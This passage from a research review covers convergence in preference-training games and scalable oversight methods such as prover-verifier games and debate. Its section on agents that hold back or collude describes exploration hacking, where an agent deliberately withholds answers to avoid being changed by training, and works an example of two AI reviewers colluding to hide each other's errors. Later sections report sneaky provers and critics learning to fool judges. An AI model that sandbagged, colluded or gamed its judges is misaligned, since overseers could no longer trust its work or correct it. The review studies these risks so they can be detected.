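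Squaring and adding these gives $x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, players who start at (1, 1) move to (1.1, 0.9), and their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a step, or 1.6-fold in 100 steps. The players spiral outward at any step size, though more slowly when the steps are smaller.

Preference games can cycle in the same way. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that switched to the best response each round would never settle. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, avoid such greedy updates for this reason when they train image generators on preferences.

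### Ways to stop the spiral

One remedy is to average over the whole run. Suppose the players in the $xy$ game take turns, so that the second player sees $x'$ before moving. They then circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. Since each of the second player's steps changes $y$ by $-\eta x'$, the average of $x$ over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{y_0 - y_T}{\eta T}.$$

The numerator stays bounded, so the average shrinks towards 0 and is below 0.03 after 1,000 steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves the same rate for a wider class of games in which every action has a positive probability at equilibrium. With simultaneous updates at a fixed step size, the average does not shrink towards 0, because $y_T$ grows faster than $T$.

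Regularisation pulls each player towards a reference point. If both players in the $xy$ game pay a penalty of 0.05 times their squared distance from 1, each simultaneous step brings them about 0.5% closer to equilibrium, but the penalties also move that equilibrium to roughly $x = 0.11$ and $y = -0.09$. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence and moves the equilibrium further. Hu and colleagues use two penalties: one keeps the policy close to the previous policy to steady training, and the other keeps it close to the reference policy to guard against reward hacking.

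Extragradient steps do not move the equilibrium. Each player takes a trial step, calculates the gradient at the new point, then applies that gradient from the original point. From (1, 1), the trial step leads to (1.1, 0.9), where the gradients are 0.9 and −1.1, so the real step leads to (1.09, 0.89). Each real step reduces the distance to equilibrium by about 0.5%. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces the method to Korpelevich in 1976. It needs two gradient calculations per step, though "optimistic" variants need only one because they reuse the previous gradient.

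The last remedy is to let one player learn much faster, so that it stays close to its best response and the slower player becomes something like a Stackelberg leader. In a prover-verifier game, the slower player should be the verifier. The remedy fails in the plain $xy$ game. With step sizes of 0.01 for one player and 1 for the other, the spiral still grows by 0.5% a step, because the fast player has no best response to settle on. If the fast player also has a penalty of $y^2/2$, its best response is $y = -x$. The slow player's gradient is then $-x$, which brings $x$ back to 0.

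### The average policy and the last one

A guarantee about the average of all the policies in a training run (average-iterate convergence) does not cover the final policy, which is usually the one developers release. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 rounds, each player had chosen heads 50.25% of the time, almost exactly the equilibrium rate of 50%. But in every round, each player's policy was to choose one side with certainty, so an opponent who knew which side could have won every time.

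Multiplicative weights, which SPPO approximates, behaves similarly. In a run of rock-paper-scissors that started near equilibrium, one player's probability of choosing rock drifted from 40% to 14% over 2,000 steps. A developer who tracked only the current policy's win rate against its current opponent would have seen a flat line, as if training had converged.

Using the average policy of a language model would mean keeping many checkpoints and picking one at random for each prompt. Last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches equilibrium, avoids this. The guarantees, as Garrido-Merchán and Cai and colleagues list them, are:

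| Method | What approaches equilibrium | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, multiplicative weights | The average | Two-player zero-sum games |
| Extragradient and optimistic steps | The last policy | Two-player zero-sum games |
| Regularised updates | The last policy, at a shifted equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum games |
| SPO, SPPO | The average | Preference games |
| INPO, COMAL, MPO | The last policy | Preference games |

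Last-iterate convergence can require more data. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives the best possible rates for players who see only their own results. After $t$ rounds, the duality gap shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$ for the average policy but as $t^{-1/4}$ for the last policy, if the bound must hold with high probability. Cutting the gap tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many rounds for the average policy and 10,000 times as many for the last. The difference disappears if each player also sees the other's actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) points out that preference training meets this condition, because both responses in a comparison are recorded. But these results concern games with a modest number of actions, and a language model has far more possible responses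 than it could try.

### Measuring the duality gap

Once a preference game includes KL penalties, the duality gap becomes

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi, \pi_2),$$

where $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the first policy's win rate adjusted for both penalties. Without the penalties, a gap of 0.1 means that the best rival wins 55% of comparisons.

Nobody can search every policy for the best rival to a language model. A developer can train a rival, but the rival's win rate gives only a lower bound on the unpenalised gap. If the rival wins 60% of the time, the gap is at least 0.2. If it wins half the time, either the policy is near equilibrium or the rival was poorly trained.

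The KL penalty seems to offer a way round this, because the best rival then has a formula, and its score is

$$\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A developer could estimate the average in this formula by sampling from the reference policy, but rare responses can dominate it. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and the developer tests the reference policy itself. Almost every response wins half its comparisons, but one in a thousand nearly always wins. The true gap is 0.31, but a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of missing the rare one, in which case the estimated gap is zero.

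### Winning responses that training never tries

Training can miss the rare response for the same reason. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study INPO, which compares responses drawn from the current policy. A strong response that the policy hardly ever produces never enters a comparison. They construct a game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap stays above a fixed size throughout training if

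$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples per round and $T$ the number of rounds. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, training could use 1.8 billion samples and still be stuck. INPO's last-iterate guarantee doesn't help here, since it takes the win rates as known.

The proposed alternative, ENPO, adds an explorer, a second policy that produces responses where the existing comparisons leave the most uncertainty. Another term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the last one. ENPO's guarantee no longer depends exponentially on $1/\beta$, but the number of comparisons in round $t$ grows as $t^3$, reaching about a million in round 100.

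Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a version that needs less compute, on a language model with 8 billion parameters. At the default step size, DENPO and INPO both won about 51% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 36% before training. With steps eight times larger and a KL penalty a quarter as strong, DENPO won 55% and INPO only 18%. DENPO is clearly more stable, but Nan and colleagues report benchmark scores and not the duality gap, so it is hard to say whether DENPO gets closer to equilibrium. A reward model also supplied the training comparisons, so the preferences contained no cycles. INPO's progress at the default setting, where $\beta$ was only 0.0025, suggests that the constructed game is much harder than ordinary chatbot training.

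### Which equilibrium training finds

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium, so it matters little which one training finds. In other games it can matter a lot. Garrido-Merchán uses a version of the stag hunt that gives each hunter 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 1 for going after the stag alone. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner joins in more than two thirds of the time. When the hunters usually choose the better reply and only rarely make mistakes, both hunt hares 99.995% of the time. More training would not change this, because hunting hares better withstands a partner's mistakes.

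Developers can influence which equilibrium agents learn by adding rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the later potentials cancel and the discounted total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. A single agent's optimal policy therefore stays the same, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

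*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the argument to several agents. If the others' policies are fixed, shaping adds the same constant to all of an agent's options, so its best responses and the set of Nash equilibria stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any shaping reward of another form may change the equilibria of some game.

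But shaping also changes what agents try early in training, and so which equilibrium they end up in. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents that could take a safe reward of 9 or try to coordinate, earning 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they didn't. They ran each version 100 times:

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The agents learned to coordinate in 72% of runs |
| Potential-based, favouring coordination | They coordinated in 100% |
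| Potential-based, favouring mismatched actions | They coordinated in 0% and took the safe reward instead |
| Not potential-based, favouring mismatched actions | They learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game |

A designer who checks only that shaping preserves the equilibria could therefore still make the outcome worse.

### Agents that hold back or collude

Training can miss good moves by chance, but an agent might also avoid them on purpose. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this exploration hacking. The agent withholds its best answer so that training will not change its behaviour. For example, a debater could know the objection that would expose a false argument but never raise it, so training could not reinforce raising it. AISI treats whether this happens in practice as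 an open question.

AISI suggests a test in which developers hold one player fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed player's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The test works only if the second player looks for the winning move. If the second player is a copy of the first and also holds back, the reward will stay level even though the fixed player was holding back.

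Collusion needs two agents to hold back together. Suppose two AI systems review each other's work every week, and both always contain an error. Each earns 1 if its own work passes and 0.5 for reporting the other's error. If both stay silent, each earns 1 a week. One that reports earns 1.5 once, but if the other then reports every week in return, both earn only 0.5 from then on. With discount factor $\gamma$, silence is at least as good when

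$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ge 1.5 + \frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is at least one half. Here collusion is an equilibrium, and training that converged perfectly could still find it.

A zero-sum reward removes this incentive, which is a good reason to keep debate strictly zero-sum. It doesn't prevent two copies of a model from cooperating because they share an aim outside the game. Each would get more reward by exposing the other, but training can reinforce this only if one of them sometimes exposes the other.

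### How close is close enough?

Approximate equilibria are arguably enough. In a preference game without penalties, a gap of 0.02 means no rival wins more than 51% of comparisons, an edge that hardly matters to a chatbot's users. The preference model's errors are probably larger. The safety case for debate also requires only an approximate equilibrium.

But an average gap of 0.02 could come from 2% of prompts on which a rival wins every time. Prover-estimator debate also requires training to get very close to equilibrium, because only about $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ of reward separates right answers from wrong ones, where $\rho$ is the argument's error amplification and $d$ the number of levels. If a prover's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best possible reward, the bounds allow it to answer wrongly in up to about $\varepsilon \rho^{d+1}$ of cases, even ignoring the estimator's errors. With $\rho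 = 4$ and five levels, keeping that bound below 1% requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.000002. A win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, which is far too large to detect a gap that small.

So approximate convergence is good enough for improving a chatbot's answers, where developers can judge the results directly. But a safety argument that relies on the equilibrium requires far more precision than anyone can currently measure this way.

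### Testing with known exploits

Researchers could begin with games small enough to solve exactly. They could fix a few hundred responses to each prompt, collect the win rate for every pair, and train a language model to choose among the responses. Calculating the duality gap of the last policy and of the average policy would then show which methods in the table have guarantees that still hold when a neural network does the learning.

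For open-ended responses, researchers could plant a secret weakness, such as a rare phrase that makes the preference model favour any answer containing it. Several teams would then train rivals against the finished policy with increasing amounts of computation. If the rivals regularly found planted weaknesses of varying rarity, their failure to find others would be real evidence that the policy is close to equilibrium. In debate, the planted weakness could be an error of a kind the opponent has spotted elsewhere. An opponent that kept missing such errors only when its reward depended on finding them would probably be holding back.

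## Can a weaker judge reward a stronger system correctly?

Even if training reaches an equilibrium, it favours true answers only if the judge favours them too. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts a true answer with probability $a$ and the most convincing false one with probability $b$, the true answer has a higher expected reward only when $a$ is greater than $b$. Supporters of verifiers and debate hope that a verifier's good questions or an opponent's objections can keep $a$ above $b$ even when the system knows far more than the judge.

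As with learned verifiers, average accuracy is a poor guide to $b$. Trials in which the AI systems have learned to win are therefore more informative than trials with untrained systems, but they are rarer.

### Making solutions easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a team at OpenAI trained a large language model (the prover) to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's.

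Training alternated between the two models for several rounds. The verifier learned from the known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier, with a random instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Its reward depended on $v$, the amount by which the verifier's score exceeded the average for a batch of its solutions:

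| Role | Correct, above average | Incorrect, above average | At or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | $v$ | $-v$ | −1 |
| **Sneaky** | $-v$ | $v$ | −1 |

The flat penalty trained the prover to put convincing the verifier first. The researchers also tried giving a fixed low reward to every solution whose correctness didn't match the prover's role, such as a correct solution from the sneaky prover. This worked less well, probably because the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

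Each new verifier was trained on the errors from earlier rounds, so the sneaky prover took longer to find one that fooled it, and its errors became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then correctly calculated her father's age from that as 75.

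The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. After training with the game, people could check the helpful prover's final solutions as accurately as those it wrote before training. But the game improved correctness only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall the team calls a "legibility tax".

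Encouragingly, training against a small model also helped people, even though they took no part in it. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The researchers estimated something close to $b$ by training new provers solely to fool the finished verifiers. After the first round, a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack for as long as the attacks ran. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last of the five rounds. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the game became unstable. A larger gap in ability therefore seems to make the method less reliable, although the researchers did not tune its settings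 for every size.

The method also needs known answers to train both models. The researchers suggest that models trained this way might also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers, but they did not test this.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They train the first, a solver, only to be correct and then freeze it. The second, a translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

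On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax has almost disappeared, largely by design, because the translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. The more important question is whether the translator's versions are easier to check. Kim and Lee saw shorter and better structured solutions, but did not test them on people. They also acknowledge that the prover in their ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result.

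The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. On those problems, a faithful translator has to present a false answer as convincingly as it can, so only the verifier can protect the user.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Early trials of debate mostly used QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judge could not see it. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

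In 2022, short debates between people did not help judges significantly. Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with skilled human debaters. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a consultant. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on why people overseeing AI may accept its mistakes, cites a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

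In these trials, much of the benefit may come from the quotations, which show the judge evidence that was previously hidden. A judge who can already see everything benefits only if the debaters reason better or notice more than the judge does. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested weak model judges in this situation on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

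### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its trials, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

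They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight:

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
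| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as one more opinion instead of checking it.

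Where debate worked, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training the debaters. The experiment covered only five pairings, so the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. It also can't show how a critic would behave after being rewarded for winning.

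### Training the solver and the critic to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgements supply the reward. One model learned to play both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems. A smaller model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that judged its solution correct, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

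On new problems, the best accuracy that each type of reward produced was:

| Source of reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

What happened after these peaks matters more than the gain of 2 points. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the solver had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy held up and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training may therefore explain some of this stability, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

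The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The researchers prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which could also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake. They think that training with debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

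This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve a reward under training pressure. But the judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems alone, so the trained solver was only moderately better than the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique offset this effect.

### People who start with a false belief

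Human judges bring their own opinions to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for people and several kinds of model judge, and found that every kind of judge was more accurate with debate. Model judges that imitated particular people were the most accurate, at 78.5%, when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in which 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters' only advantage was greater knowledge, since they had no text hidden from the participants.

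Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because participants who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

Judges were more often correct when they were confident. When the researchers pooled these participants with a group who later discussed their answers, 61% of all judgements made after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could use only the confident judgements as rewards, but in this case would have to discard nearly three quarters of the total. Debaters trained on the confident judgements might also learn to make people confident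 in false answers.

Model judges gave mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results from model judges therefore can't reliably replace trials with people.

### Questioning a single system

People who use a chatbot usually have no second system to criticise it, but they can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when this is enough. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most $q$, and the person performs each check correctly with probability at least $c$. The false claim then passes with probability at most

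$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after $n$ passes if $\bar q^{\,n}$ is no larger than the risk they will tolerate. The bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. But each extra check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. If the model always gives adequate answers, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is only $c^n$.

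For example, a quick random test can check whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, and it catches a wrong result at least half the time. If a person performs each test correctly 90% of the time, a result must pass six tests to keep the risk of accepting a false one below 5%. The person is then guaranteed to accept a true result only 53% of the time. If the person is right 99% of the time, five tests are enough, and a true result has at least a 95% chance of being accepted.

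Other tasks are much less suitable for random checks. Suppose a chatbot claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, but it violates one. Each random check has a 1% chance of finding the violation, so even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 299 of them to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks. Random checks save effort only when an error would show up in a large share of the possible checks.

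The theorem assumes values for $q$ and $c$, so anyone applying it has to justify both. The paper's simulations had no human participants, so they don't show how reliably people check things.

### Questioning without training

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a similar procedure with untrained models. A prover answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five smaller claims. A verifier challenged the weakest claim, then accepted, rejected or asked again. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

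With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers to graduate-level science questions met this standard. Of these, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and checking whether all the answers matched, did better but needed more than twice as many model calls. The answers all matched on 72% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 91.5% of those.

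On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, the same pair's accepted answers were correct less often than the others, at 15.2% against 22.3%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it could not evaluate. With stronger models in both roles, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were again correct more often than the others, at 59.0% against 31.0%.

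Training on the weak verifier's verdicts would have rewarded the wrong answers more often. Sedoc and colleagues describe the reversal as a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the right answers, but they needed the right answers to calculate it. They also assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, but a prover trained to win acceptance might not.

### Persuasive systems and shared mistakes

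In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result makes consultancy look risky as a source of reward, but it does not show that people accept false claims more readily than true ones, because a decision to donate has no correct answer. Wen and colleagues had already found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained, even though the model was not especially capable.

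Debate relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell. Khan's results support this for claims that a debater can back with a quotation, but some of Carro and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. After a debate, they had panels of three copies of the same model discuss the verdict. Judges who were alone in holding the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who were alone in holding the wrong view. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up the wrong view more often than the correct one. The researchers had instructed the judges to hold particular beliefs, so the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more firmly.

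A systematic judge error, such as a preference for long answers, is more dangerous than random errors because a debater can learn to exploit it every time. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries could limit the damage.

Juries help only if their members make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. They are both wrong on a share

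$$0.01 + 0.09\,\rho$$

of the questions, which is 1% if their errors are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries that used a single model from the Qwen3 family. At 0.95, both judges are wrong on 9.6% of questions, so the second one adds almost nothing. For MiniMax models, the correlation was about 0.7. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

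*SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with small models. Its best jury of three was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 points better than its best single judge. Three judges of that quality would reach about 97% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Combining human verdicts may help somewhat more. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, about 4 points more than individuals.

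Better judges also reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *When the Judge Changes*, adding irrelevant padding to an answer produced a bias of 0.55 in the weakest model and about 0.13 in the strongest. A trained debater could still look for the remaining bias.

### What a convincing trial would need

Most trials so far leave out at least one feature that matters for systems more capable than their judges:

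| Study | Judge's disadvantage | Did the AI systems train against a judge? | Did people judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Could not see the text | The researchers made them more persuasive | Yes |
| *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* | Smaller model; little time for people | Yes, using known answers | Only after training |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker model | No | No |
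| Kenton and colleagues | Smaller model | Yes, without known answers | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Less knowledge | No | Yes |

A better trial would use questions that the judges cannot answer alone, even with all the evidence. The researchers would know the answers but keep them out of training. Debaters would train on people's verdicts until their rewards stopped rising. The researchers would then freeze the critic and train a new system solely to win with false answers, which would give a realistic estimate of $b$. For comparison, other judges would spend the same time working alone, with a consultant, or with a single written critique.

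The trial would also need many questions of each type. If a trick works on only 1% of questions, it takes about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

There may be no answer key for systems far beyond human ability, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller gaps between judge and system. They could repeat the trial with judges at several ability levels and see whether $b$ rises as the gap widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game in this way. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.
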